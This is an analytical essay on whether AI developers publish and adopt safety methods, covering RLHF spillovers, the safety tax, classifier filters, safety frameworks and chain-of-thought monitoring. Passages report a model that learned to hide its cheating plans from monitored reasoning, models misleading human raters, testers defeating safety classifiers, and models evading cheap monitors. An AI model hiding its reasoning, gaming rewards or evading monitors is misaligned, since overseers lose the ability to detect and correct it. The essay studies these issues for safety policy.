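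Two Anthropic researchers described a more open policy. The first, speaking in late 2023, said that Anthropic would publish safety research even if doing so hurt it commercially, though it did not publish everything. The second, speaking in 2025, said that researchers were generally free to publish but weighed a paper's usefulness against the work of writing it. Both accounts come from company insiders and reached the public second-hand.

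It is fairly certain that the leading laboratories keep some safety research internal. Nobody outside knows how much they keep, how useful it is, or how often they keep it for commercial reasons rather than because they lack time to publish it.

A laboratory may also lose staff if it keeps its research secret. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, a company that tracks researchers' moves. In mid-2023 DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 it hired only about two. Zeki's researchers think the tighter publication rules may have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions.

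The timing fits, but there are other explanations. Staff told Nolan about large cash offers from rivals, shares in companies that were not yet public, and frustration with Google's place in the race. French-Owen criticised OpenAI for not publishing enough, yet it hired 5.7 people for each one it lost in 2025. If researchers cared mainly about publishing, it is hard to see why OpenAI would do better than DeepMind.

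Staff movements also limit what secrecy can achieve, because researchers who join a competitor still know what they learned at their old company. A quarter of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, and 14 per cent went to OpenAI.

Rivals can also share methods privately. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety*, the talks began after DeepMind's Demis Hassabis proposed an American standards body in July. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* describes the talks as covering cooperation on safety, not a broader agreement to slow development. OpenAI did not explain what the cooperation covered, so it is unclear whether the companies are exchanging methods.

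Private sharing could suit methods that would help attackers if published, but it would leave out most of the field, including the Chinese developers of open-weight models. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, raises a related worry in InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) that calls for stricter safety could help the leading laboratories keep their lead by letting them write the rules for everyone else.

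### Does an alignment method give its owner an edge?

Publishing would be easy to justify if alignment methods had no competitive value. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, an online essay, makes this argument about states. Suppose the United States discovers a better way to detect deceptive outputs. If it keeps the method secret, its adversaries will continue to build less safe systems, and one might escape human control. If it publishes the method, its adversaries' systems become safer and the United States stays ahead, because the method doesn't help anyone train a bigger model. The essay argues that any loss of lead time would be tiny compared with the reduction in the risk of catastrophe.

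The argument depends on what counts as a capability. A model's capabilities can mean all the tasks it could perform, or only those that people can actually get it to perform. An alignment method can leave the first set unchanged and still greatly expand the second, because its purpose is to make the model do what people want.

The essay's claim that alignment methods don't help anyone win wars or build better products is too strong, because these methods can make an AI agent more reliable. Suppose an agent has a 1 per cent chance of departing from its instructions at each step, and any departure ruins the task. It will complete a 100-step task about 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). If an alignment method cuts that chance to 0.1 per cent, the agent will complete the task about 90 per cent of the time. Far more customers would pay for the more reliable agent, and a military would also prefer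 it, even though the method adds nothing to the agent's knowledge.

The essay acknowledges part of this problem. It places methods on a spectrum between alignment and capabilities, and lists interpretability tools, evaluation benchmarks, monitoring systems and the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) as mostly alignment. For mixed methods, it suggests removing the details that would help with capabilities or, if that is impossible, accepting a small downside.

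Red-teaming results may include attacks that still work, so publishing them in full could help people misuse a model. An evaluation can lose its value if its questions end up in the training data of later models. Both kinds of work can be worth publishing, but a developer may need to withhold the working attacks or the exact questions.

A safety score alone may not show how much of an improvement is specific to safety. Ren and colleagues, in *Safetywashing* (2024), compared a range of models and found that scores on many popular safety benchmarks rose with general capability. A developer could improve such a score by building a more powerful model.

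### The case of human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-known example of a capability spillover from alignment research. A team from OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, showed how to use it with modern neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They wanted to train systems to do things that people can recognise but cannot easily define in code, such as a backflip. A person watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. The robot learned the move from about 900 of these choices, which took less than an hour to make.

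The choices train a "reward model", which gives each output a score and predicts which of two outputs a person would prefer. If it gives output A a score of *r*ₐ and output B a score of *r*ᵦ, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

exp(*r*ₐ) / [exp(*r*ₐ) + exp(*r*ᵦ)]

People should prefer an output that scores one point higher than another about 73 per cent of the time, and one that scores two points higher about 88 per cent of the time. The developer then trains the main model to produce outputs with high scores.

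In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3, a large language model that could continue almost any text but often failed to do what a user asked. They trained a new version, InstructGPT, in three stages with the help of about 40 contractors. First, the contractors wrote examples of good answers, which the model learned to imitate. Then they ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, the researchers trained InstructGPT to earn high scores from the reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from the version trained by imitation. Without such a penalty, a model may learn to give strange answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

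The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT about 85 per cent of the time. Training InstructGPT took less than 2 per cent of the computing that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.

InstructGPT was also safer in some ways. It made up information about half as often as GPT-3 in tasks that required it to rely on a given text, and it produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs when asked to be respectful. But it was no better on measures of bias. It was also more toxic than GPT-3 when asked to be toxic, because the researchers had trained it to follow instructions, including bad ones.

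Human feedback also had a safety tax, since early versions of InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of reading and translation. The researchers removed most of this loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training into the new training. For a company that wanted to sell a chatbot, the remaining loss was trivial next to the improvement.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and described it as a sibling of InstructGPT. It attracted users faster than almost any earlier consumer product, and competitors hurried to release their own chatbots. Anthropic had already published work on human feedback that year, along with some of the data. Meta used human feedback to train Llama 2, which it released for download in 2023. By then, training on human feedback, which began as alignment research, had become a standard part of building a commercial chatbot.

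### Did publishing it make the world safer?

Christiano defended the research in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He regards human feedback as the simplest plausible approach to alignment, and thinks researchers needed to get it working before they could study its failures and develop better methods. For example, people can't reliably rate answers they don't understand, so later methods might use AI to help them judge.

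Christiano also doubts that the work accelerated AI very much. Developers could have made useful chatbots by training models to imitate good answers, and they had a strong commercial reason to discover human feedback for themselves. Even if the research did bring some progress forward, he thinks going without it would also have been dangerous, because people would have underestimated what their models could do and progress might have been more sudden once they found out. He does not claim that all research on human feedback is good for safety.

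Critics, including Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, think Christiano underestimates the commercial effect. They argue that human feedback helped make ChatGPT a success, which brought money and competitors into the race, and that safety researchers therefore helped shorten the time available for safety research. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper et al., 2023) points out weaknesses in the method itself. People make mistakes when they rate answers, and a model can learn to win their approval by misleading them. If it does, human feedback might remove the obvious faults that would have made developers cautious while leaving more serious ones in place.

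The main disagreement is over what would have happened without the research. Later work partly supports Christiano. In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou and colleagues trained a model with 65 billion parameters to imitate just 1,000 carefully chosen answers, without using human ratings. In 65 per cent of comparisons, people judged its answers equal to or better than those of an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. But Zhou and colleagues ran this experiment after ChatGPT had shown what a good chatbot looked like, so the result cannot establish that imitation would have produced an equally successful product in 2022.

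The dates suggest that the effect on the race also depends on whether a developer publishes a paper or releases a product. OpenAI published the InstructGPT paper in March 2022, almost nine months before ChatGPT. Competitors could read it all that time, but the rush began only when millions of people started using ChatGPT. If OpenAI had launched ChatGPT and kept the paper secret, most of the commercial excitement would probably have followed anyway, but competitors would have had less help making their own chatbots behave.

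Publishing the method therefore seems easier to defend than the critics suggest, at least once OpenAI had decided to sell products based on it. It is much harder to say whether the research as a whole lowered total risk. That depends on how many months of progress the research added and how much later safety work needed it, and nobody has measured either.

### Trading discoveries for restraint

A leading developer might trade its knowledge instead of giving it to everyone. *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft by Stafford and Trager (2022), studies an agreement in which the leader in a technology race shares some of its discoveries and the laggard stops trying to overtake it. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power and checks that they are not building weapons.

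In this model, two states can pay for AI research in each round. Research may lead to a discovery, but it may also cause an accident that harms both states. Any discovery that advances the leading state might be transformative AI, which ends the race. The winner then benefits in every later round, while the loser is harmed.

Under the agreement, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. The laggard saves the cost of research and gains technology that the leader has already tested. The leader is certain to win, and both states suffer fewer accidents. If either state breaks the agreement, they go back to racing and never cooperate again.

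In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a state that does research has a 40 per cent chance of making a discovery in each round, and a discovery at the frontier has a 10 per cent chance of being transformative AI. A state loses 1 unit for each round of research it does. The winner gains 1 unit per round forever, and the other state loses 4. The table shows which state would accept the agreement and the laggard's chance of winning if both race, calculated from their rules.

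| Discoveries behind | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Laggard accepts? | Leader accepts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | No | Yes |
| 2 | 24% | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 17% | Yes | No |

The agreement works only when the laggard is two discoveries behind. If it is only one behind, it has too good a chance of winning to give up. If it is three behind, the leader is so likely to win anyway that it would rather keep its discoveries. Stafford and Trager call this the "Goldilocks effect".

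A large lead doesn't always prevent an agreement. If ordinary AI discoveries bring little benefit, a distant laggard may drop out on its own. If accidents are harmful enough, even a leader that is far ahead may share its discoveries to keep the laggard from causing an accident. But if ordinary discoveries are extremely valuable, no agreement is possible, whatever the size of the lead.

In this example, states cooperate less easily when less depends on the outcome. If losing reduces a state's payoff by 1 unit per round instead of 4, the laggard will accept the agreement at any gap, but the leader no longer fears defeat enough to share anything.

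Sharing knowledge can also work where paying the laggard to stay out would fail. If the leader pays money and keeps its discoveries, the gap grows until the laggard is no longer a threat and the leader can stop paying. The laggard may foresee this and never agree. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader cheats, but it also gives the laggard a better starting point if it cheats itself.

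Stafford and Trager find that if the leader could not tell whether the laggard was doing secret research, some agreements would survive and others would collapse. An agreement survives when the laggard's small chance of winning does not justify the expense of the research and the accidents it might cause. Stafford and Trager also test a case in which the laggard can't see whether the leader has made a discovery. The leader then has to share something on a fixed schedule, and the agreement can fail if the leader is unlucky and has nothing new to share.

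The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a historical example of offering technology in exchange for restraint. The United Nations General Assembly approved it in 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, and in return the treaty promised them access to peaceful nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. The treaty probably helped, though alliances with nuclear powers also gave countries a reason not to build their own. Some studies find that countries that receive civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons, so the technology offered as a reward can also make it easier to break the agreement.

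The model does not include spending on safety, though Stafford and Trager expect that there would be less pressure to cut corners if a laggard withdrew. The model suggests that an alignment method that does not improve capabilities is safe to share but may not persuade a laggard to give up the race, since the laggard wants technology it can use. A method like human feedback would be a better offer because it makes products more valuable. A developer that publishes such a method can no longer offer it in exchange for restraint, because rivals can then use it without promising anything.

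It is unclear who could make such a bargain today. The leading American companies may be too closely matched, since the lead passes between them within weeks. Chinese developers are further behind, but nobody knows whether a lag of about seven months falls in the range where both sides would agree.

### Sharing nuclear safety with an enemy

States have sometimes given safety technology to rivals without asking for restraint in return. In *Keep your enemies safer*, Ding (2024) studies why the United States helped some nuclear powers prevent accidental or unauthorised explosions but refused to help others. Everyone gains if a rival's weapons cannot go off by mistake. But a state may worry that helping will reveal its own secrets or make the rival's arsenal more usable.

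One of the technologies was the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. The Kennedy administration began installing these locks on American weapons in Europe in the early 1960s and wanted the Soviet Union to adopt similar protections. American officials could share the basic idea in public speeches and conversations, and Soviet engineers could then design their own locks without seeing an American weapon.

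Later safeguards were more complicated. Engineers built them deep inside the weapon to stop a thief from bypassing them, so an adviser might need to know how the weapon worked. The United States withheld complex safety technologies from China in the 1990s and from Pakistan around the turn of the century. It did share them with Russia after the Cold War, when scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories worked together for years.

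Ding explains this pattern by the amount of tacit knowledge that each technology requires. Tacit knowledge is practical skill that is hard to write down, such as recognising when a device is about to fail. A recipient can learn a simple safeguard from a description, but to learn a complex one, its engineers need to spend time with people who have built it, and both governments have to trust those people not to give away too much.

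These relationships are easy to lose. NTI (2026), a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear dangers, says strategic competition has derailed official cooperation on nuclear security between the United States and China. Ten years earlier, the two countries had opened a joint training centre outside Beijing. Experts from both sides still met there in July 2026, but not as official negotiators.

A published alignment method may be more like the complex safeguard than the simple lock. Training with human feedback is harder than it sounds, because a developer has to choose and instruct the raters, notice their mistakes, and recognise when the model has learned to exploit the reward model. A rival could copy the formula from a paper and still get most of this wrong.

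Hands-on help would raise the problem that the United States faced with China. To explain why a method fails on a rival's model, an engineer may need to know how the rival trained it. The engineer's advice may also reveal how their own company trains its models. Developers can reduce this risk in a way that nuclear weapons engineers rarely could, by publishing code, detailed instructions and examples of failure so that a recipient needs less private advice.

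The comparison has limits, because AI researchers change employers far more freely than weapons scientists do and can test a published method on an open-weight model without anyone's permission. Tacit knowledge may therefore spread quickly among companies in San Francisco but much more slowly between American and Chinese developers.

### Which methods are worth publishing?

Some rivals will use a published method to build more powerful systems, and some may take more risks because they feel safer. A method can still be worth publishing if it removes more danger than it adds. Suppose the rivals that would adopt it account for 60 per cent of total risk, and it would cut their share by 30 per cent. Total risk would fall by 18 per cent if nothing else changed. If the spillover also made every developer's systems more dangerous, it would have to raise their risk by about 22 per cent to cancel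 the benefit. But if the adopters account for only 10 per cent of total risk, a rise of just over 3 per cent would be enough. (These figures treat the developers' risks as small enough to add together.)

A developer deciding whether to publish a safety method should ask what the most careless rival would gain from it. A tool that detects when a model is deceiving its users gives that rival a warning it may ignore, while a method that makes an agent more obedient immediately gives it a better product. Both could be worth publishing, but the obedience method would have to remove much more risk to justify publication. The detection tool also carries some risk, because a careless developer could train its model until the warnings stop, even if the model still deceives users.

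The method should also keep working after its details are public. If attackers could defeat a monitoring system after reading how it works, its inventor could publish the evidence that it helps and share the details only with other developers. Methods that still work after publication are more valuable because their users don't have to rely on a secret that might leak.

A method is more likely to help careless rivals if it is cheap and hard to get wrong. Ideally, a team could install it from published code without advice from its inventors, and a partial version would still do some good. It also helps if outsiders can check whether a developer uses the method, because customers and governments can then ask for it.

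Finally, the developer should consider how soon someone else would find the method. If rivals would probably discover it within three months, keeping it secret can give the developer at most a three-month advantage, and publishing it can make rivals safer at most three months sooner. Rivals are most likely to rediscover methods that improve their products, because they are already looking for them. They have little reason to look for a method that only reduces the chance of a catastrophe, so if its inventor keeps it secret, the rest of the field may go without it for years.

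## Which developers adopt a published safety method, and at what cost?

A developer can copy a rival's published safety method for free, but it still faces the safety tax, the possibility that an aligned model will be weaker than an unaligned one. Anthropic researchers studied this possibility in 2021 under the name "alignment tax", according to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026).

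Safety methods can have drawbacks besides weaker performance. Some use extra computing on every customer request, and some make the model refuse harmless requests. Testing can also delay a release. In a survey included in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which compares nine developers, two companies said that an outside tester had continuous access to a model for more than two weeks before its release. A company could lose its lead during such a delay, although it can do other work on the model while it waits.

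Safety work also takes time from people who are hard to hire. Anthropic's latest paper on its safety filters has 29 authors. Z.ai, the Chinese developer also known as Zhipu, told the Future of Life Institute that its whole safety team had "10+" technical staff. A method that Anthropic finds easy to run might occupy most of a team of that size.

*SAVeR²* (2026), which proposes a way to train reasoning models to be safe, defines the performance part of the tax exactly. If *J*₀ is a model's score on reasoning tests before safety training and *J*₁ is its score afterwards, then:

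safety tax = *J*₀ − *J*₁ if the score falls, and 0 if it does not

A developer would also count any gains from safety training. The tax is negative if the training makes the product better overall, as it did when OpenAI trained its models on human feedback. Experiments are needed to find out whether a given method reduces general performance, but *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) assumes a loss, treating the tax as general performance that safety training "will inevitably sacrifice".

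### Reasoning models that lost some of their reasoning

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a developer trains a model to reason and then to refuse harmful requests. They trained three open-weight reasoning models, all built from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, on 1,000 safety examples each.

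The researchers tried two sets of examples. In one, the model refused after a brief, fixed thought, and in the other it reasoned at length before refusing. They then measured the model's average score on three maths and science tests, and how many of 1,000 harmful questions it answered harmfully. The table shows the results for the model s1.1-32B.

| Stage of training | Average test score | Harmful answers |
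|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 41% | 17% |
| After reasoning training | 63% | 60% |
| After safety training with short refusals | 32% | 1% |
| After safety training with long reasoning | 56% | 31% |

Learning to reason had made the model far more likely to answer harmful questions. Training it on short refusals fixed this almost completely, but the model then did worse on the tests than it had before it learned to reason. Training it on the longer examples lowered its score by only 7 points, but it still answered almost a third of the harmful questions.

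The safety training took about 10 minutes on eight powerful chips with the short examples and 15 with the long ones. A developer that looked only at its computing bill would think the method was almost free.

The tax also varied between models. With the longer examples, a DeepSeek model lost only one point on the science test, while its harmful answers fell from 51 to 42 per cent. Huang and colleagues suspect it lost so little because the examples, written by another DeepSeek model, resembled its own reasoning. The third model, LIMO, lost eight points and became no safer, with its harmful answers going from 29.5 to 30.5 per cent.

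These figures probably overstate what a large company would lose. Huang and colleagues used a simple form of safety training, whereas a commercial developer can mix safety examples with reasoning problems and adjust the mixture until the loss is small. The short refusals may also have taught the model to stop thinking early, which would hurt it on any hard question. One of the three tests has just 30 questions, so a fall from 40 to 30 per cent means three more wrong answers. The researchers who created the longer examples had found that training on them improved reasoning on some tests.

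Since then, researchers have found several ways to reduce the safety tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* describes a method that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning during safety training, and reports evidence that training examples with shorter reasoning give a better balance between safety and reasoning ability. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* covers a comparison in which merging different versions of a model did best, though a slight loss remained. *SAVeR²* selects examples of moderate difficulty and rewards the model for answers that a program can check. Much of this work is public and uses open-weight models, so a small developer can try it without inventing anything.

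### A filter that became much cheaper

The overhead of a single safety method can fall quickly, as it did for Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers". These are smaller AI models that monitor conversations with Claude and block requests for help with weapons such as biological or chemical ones. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples based on a set of rules, or "constitution", about what to allow.

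The first version of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers used one classifier to check the user's request and another to check Claude's answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that this added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model and raised the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points. That increase is about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and Anthropic said it was not statistically significant.

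*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes three changes. The first was to replace the two classifiers with one that reads the request and the answer together, because an answer can look harmless without the question. This "exchange classifier" was harder to evade but used about 50 per cent more compute than the old system.

They then put a classifier that needs less computing in front of it. This first classifier checks all the traffic and passes on about a tenth for a closer look. Many false alarms are acceptable at this stage because the classifier only refers conversations and does not refuse them. Finally, they replaced the first classifier with a "probe", a simple formula applied to numbers the main model has already computed while writing its answer, which adds almost no computing.

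The next table compares the four systems. An attack counts as a serious weakness if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The middle two cost figures are estimates based on the ratios that Cunningham and colleagues report.

| System | Extra computing | Serious weaknesses per million queries |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 24% | 19 |
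| Exchange classifier | about 36% | 9 |
| Exchange classifier in two stages | about 7% | 9 |
| Two stages with probes | about 1% | Lowest of the four |

For a company that spends $10 billion a year running its models, the cost would fall from about $2.4 billion to $100 million a year. In a trial on real traffic, the final system flagged only one in 2,000 conversations.

The savings are better established than the gain in security. Testers found only two serious weaknesses in the exchange classifier, compared with 13 in the older system, but they sent it far fewer queries. With so few discoveries, luck could explain the difference in rates. With a lot of effort and automated tools, experts outside the official testing programme also found ways to defeat the probe-free two-stage system on all the questions. Nobody managed this against the final system in more than 1,700 hours of testing. All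 the authors work at Anthropic, so the result still needs an outside check.

A rival that waited a year could have adopted a better filter for about a twenty-fifth of the original cost. Falling costs help safety methods spread, but they also give every developer a reason to let someone else go first.

### Two kinds of developer

Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to prevent harm from misaligned AI, argues that whether a developer adopts even a cheap filter depends on why it pursues safety at all. Its *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* contrasts two situations.

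A "rushed reasonable developer" cares about the same risks as the person advising it, but competition limits how much it can give up to reduce them. For example, it may believe that it would be disastrous if a rival a year behind caught up. This developer adopts whatever reduces risk most relative to what it must give up. Inventors can help by making methods less burdensome or more effective, and anything that relieves the competitive pressure increases how much the developer will give up for safety.

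Other developers care less about these risks and act because they are under pressure. If the pressure comes from employees who can threaten to quit and know which measures work, the result may be much the same, since they will ask for the most safety they can get at a given cost to the company. But if it comes from regulators, the public or poorly informed staff, the company will buy whatever satisfies those people.

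Suppose a company is willing to lose 5 per cent of its speed. Monitoring its own AI agents would remove 20 per cent of the risk and slow the company by 2 per cent. Adopting a new alignment method would remove 15 per cent of the risk and slow it by 3 per cent. Publishing a weekly safety score would remove almost no risk and slow it by 1 per cent. A reasonable developer would choose monitoring and the alignment method, but a company whose critics had heard only of the safety score might publish the score and do nothing else.

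If a researcher then cut the cost of the alignment method from 3 per cent to 1 per cent, the reasonable developer could spend the other 2 per cent on something else. The pressured company would probably do nothing, because its critics were not asking for the method.

Reasonable developers adopt the methods that give the best results for the resources they require, while pressured developers adopt methods that are easy to explain, easy to check and popular with influential people. This is one reason Redwood Research favours AI control, which means safeguards that work even if the model is trying to get around them. An outsider can test such a safeguard by attacking it, but testing whether a model has good intentions is much harder. A reader of the essay objected that models that are good at hacking could defeat many cheap monitors.

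In theory, a law could make a pressured company behave like a reasonable one by capping the risk it may impose and letting it choose how to stay under the cap. Redwood Research doubts this will happen. In an essay, it guesses that companies will impose roughly a 10 or 20 per cent risk of an AI takeover each year, and that a government that believed this would take far more drastic action than setting a cap. It therefore expects companies to meet any legal limit by submitting inaccurate risk assessments.

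The theory leaves out at least one common case, a developer that neither worries about the risk nor faces much pressure and so would adopt only methods that improve its product. Real companies also fit different descriptions at different times and for different methods. Still, the theory usefully predicts that if pressure matters more than cost, developers will copy the visible parts of a safety practice more readily than the parts that reduce risk.

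### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a document in which a developer explains which dangerous capabilities it will test for, what results would count as a warning, and how it will respond. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that most frameworks contain the same basic parts, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities and plans to protect model weights from theft.

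The Future of Life Institute asked seven outside experts to grade nine developers on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. The table compares each developer's grade for its framework with its grade for risk assessment, which covers tests companies have run rather than promised. The middle column gives each company's own account of how far it has put its framework into practice.

| Developer | Framework | Company's own account | Risk assessment |
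|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− | Mostly in place | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | In progress | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | Fully in place | C+ |
| Meta | C− | Mostly in place | D+ |
| xAI | D | No reply | D− |
| Z.ai | D−, none published | None yet | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D−, none published | No reply | F |
| DeepSeek | F, none published | No reply | F |
| Mistral | F, none published | No reply | F |

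Companies with better frameworks also tend to do more testing, but having a framework doesn't guarantee much. xAI's framework includes thresholds, but the reviewers found no procedure linking them to its decisions about releasing a model. They also found that OpenAI's leaders can overrule its safety advisers, and that it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the approval of top executives. Most of the thresholds in these frameworks have no numbers, so it is hard for an outsider to tell when a company has crossed one.

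Companies' own accounts don't help much either. Google DeepMind says its framework is fully in place and OpenAI says its own is still in progress, yet the reviewers gave OpenAI a slightly better grade. DeepMind may have promised less, or OpenAI may have been more candid. The Institute could not verify the companies' claims, so it had to assume their official reports were true.

The grades also reflect the Institute's own views to some extent. In another part of the index, a company gets credit for answering the Institute's survey and for endorsing a statement, organised by the Institute, that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. The framework grades are less open to this objection, but the experts could still weigh the evidence as they liked. Small differences between companies therefore mean little, though the gap between Anthropic and DeepSeek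 is hard to attribute to the Institute's views or the experts' discretion alone.

The index also leaves out Moonshot, the leading open-weight developer, which is an important gap in the comparison.

### Safeguards against biological misuse

The leading closed-weight developers adopted stronger biological safeguards within about three months of one another. Anthropic switched on its classifiers for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, when it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone build a biological weapon. OpenAI took similar precautions with ChatGPT Agent in July, and Google with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (2025) describes a fast classifier that picks out conversations about biology and a slower reasoning model that examines them, much like Anthropic's later two-stage design.

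The three companies may not have imitated one another, although it looks that way. All three already had frameworks that required them to act at a certain level of biological capability, and their models were reaching that level at about the same time. They would also have had good reason to arrive at the two-stage design independently, because it saves money. The common factor was probably their earlier decision to set a threshold.

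Other developers have weaker records. xAI's model card for Grok 4 (2025) describes filters for requests about biological and chemical weapons, but the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found "gaping holes" in xAI's testing for dangerous capabilities. One reviewer thought Meta's framework did too little about chemical and biological risks, though Meta pays outsiders who find flaws related to catastrophic risks.

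The price of a filter hardly matters for open-weight developers. DeepSeek or Moonshot can put a filter in front of the chatbot on its own website, but anyone who downloads the model can run it without one, however good the filter is. These developers need safeguards inside the model that survive further training, and they need to know how dangerous the model could become before they publish it. OpenAI tried to find this out before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models by training them to be better at biology and hacking. It did not run this test on GPT-5.5, because it does not release that model's weights.

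There is little independent evidence about how well these safeguards work. The Future of Life Institute examined a flagship model from each of the nine companies, and no company had run a human uplift trial on its model. Such a trial compares people with and without the model's help to see whether it makes them better at a dangerous task. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of how models behave under attack. Its results show that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

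### Keeping written reasoning honest

A reasoning model's written working, or "chain of thought", can reveal that the model is planning to cheat. Developers can use this as a warning only if they do not train the model to make its reasoning look good. In 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that when they penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat, it learned to hide the plans and carried on cheating.

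Avoiding this mistake takes no extra computing, because the developer only has to leave the reasoning out of whatever it rewards or punishes. Its rivals agree with the principle, but with a qualification. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, recommends in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that companies publish tests of how well people can monitor a model's reasoning and, "all else equal", prefer not to train the reasoning to "look nice". The phrase "all else equal" leaves a company plenty of room to train the reasoning anyway when it is under pressure.

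OpenAI has made the strongest public commitments. Its policy is not to grade written reasoning during training, and it has promised to report how easy its models' reasoning is to monitor and how well the models can control what they write in it. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, OpenAI supported caution about training that could teach a model to hide its reasoning. It did not select the principle that companies should disclose such training, although it has disclosed some.

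In May 2026, OpenAI reported that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It had fixed the problem and found no clear sign that the reasoning had become harder to monitor. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* concluded that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 per cent of the concern the accident would otherwise have caused.

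Anthropic accidentally trained against its models' chain of thought more than once. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* praises the company for reporting the errors but argues that they cast doubt on its safety assessments. A company cannot be sure what its tests of a model mean without knowing how it trained that model. The problem could get worse if development speeds up and AI systems take over more of the work.

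These accidents show that a method can require no extra computing and still take a lot of work to follow. A large company trains its models on many kinds of task, with different teams writing the rewards, and somebody has to check that none of those rewards depends on the model's reasoning. This checking takes staff attention, which is scarcest when a company is rushing to finish a model.

Outside researchers complained in 2025 that Google DeepMind and xAI did not say whether they trained on written reasoning. DeepSeek disclosed in its R1 paper (2025) that it trained the model to be harmless by judging the entire response, including the reasoning, though it may have changed its approach since then. Its choice was understandable because its chatbot shows users the full reasoning, which might upset them. OpenAI hides the raw reasoning from its customers, so it loses little by leaving it unpleasant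 to read.

The same commercial choice can therefore mean that one company gives up almost nothing to adopt a safety method while another gives up a lot. It also affects what outsiders can check. Anyone can read DeepSeek's reasoning, but nobody can tell from it how much training has tidied it up. With OpenAI, outsiders mostly have to rely on the company's reports and the few reviewers it lets in.

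### Does a careful developer start a race to the top?

Anthropic has long argued that a careful company can raise standards across the industry by setting an example. When it published its first safety framework in September 2023, it hoped other laboratories would do the same and create a "race to the top", in which developers would have to solve safety problems before building more powerful models. In a 2024 interview, Dario Amodei said that rivals had followed Anthropic into interpretability research, partly because no company wants to look like the irresponsible one.

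The spread of safety frameworks gives this idea some support. OpenAI published its framework three months after Anthropic did, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, before any law required it. Both companies may have been planning frameworks anyway, since METR was encouraging the whole industry to adopt them. But Anthropic had at least shown that a company could publish one and stay competitive.

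After that, governments prompted much of the adoption. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks in time for the next summit, in February 2025. Meta and xAI did so that month, though xAI's was only a draft. Mistral and Zhipu made the same promise but still had no framework in mid-2026. California has since required large developers by law to have frameworks, and the Future of Life Institute links the latest round of updates to approaching deadlines in the United States and Europe.

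Anthropic's example may therefore have had its greatest effect through governments, which could ask for what companies had already shown to be practical. This is a benefit, but it is different from companies competing to be the safest.

Interpretability is a less convincing example of rivals following Anthropic's lead. Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's work in the field, studied it at Google and OpenAI before he helped found Anthropic, so both companies could have continued that research without Anthropic's example.

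A leading developer's example can also lower standards. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened earlier promises to pause, and one Future of Life Institute reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined frameworks "across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes more broadly that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have put anything lasting in its place.

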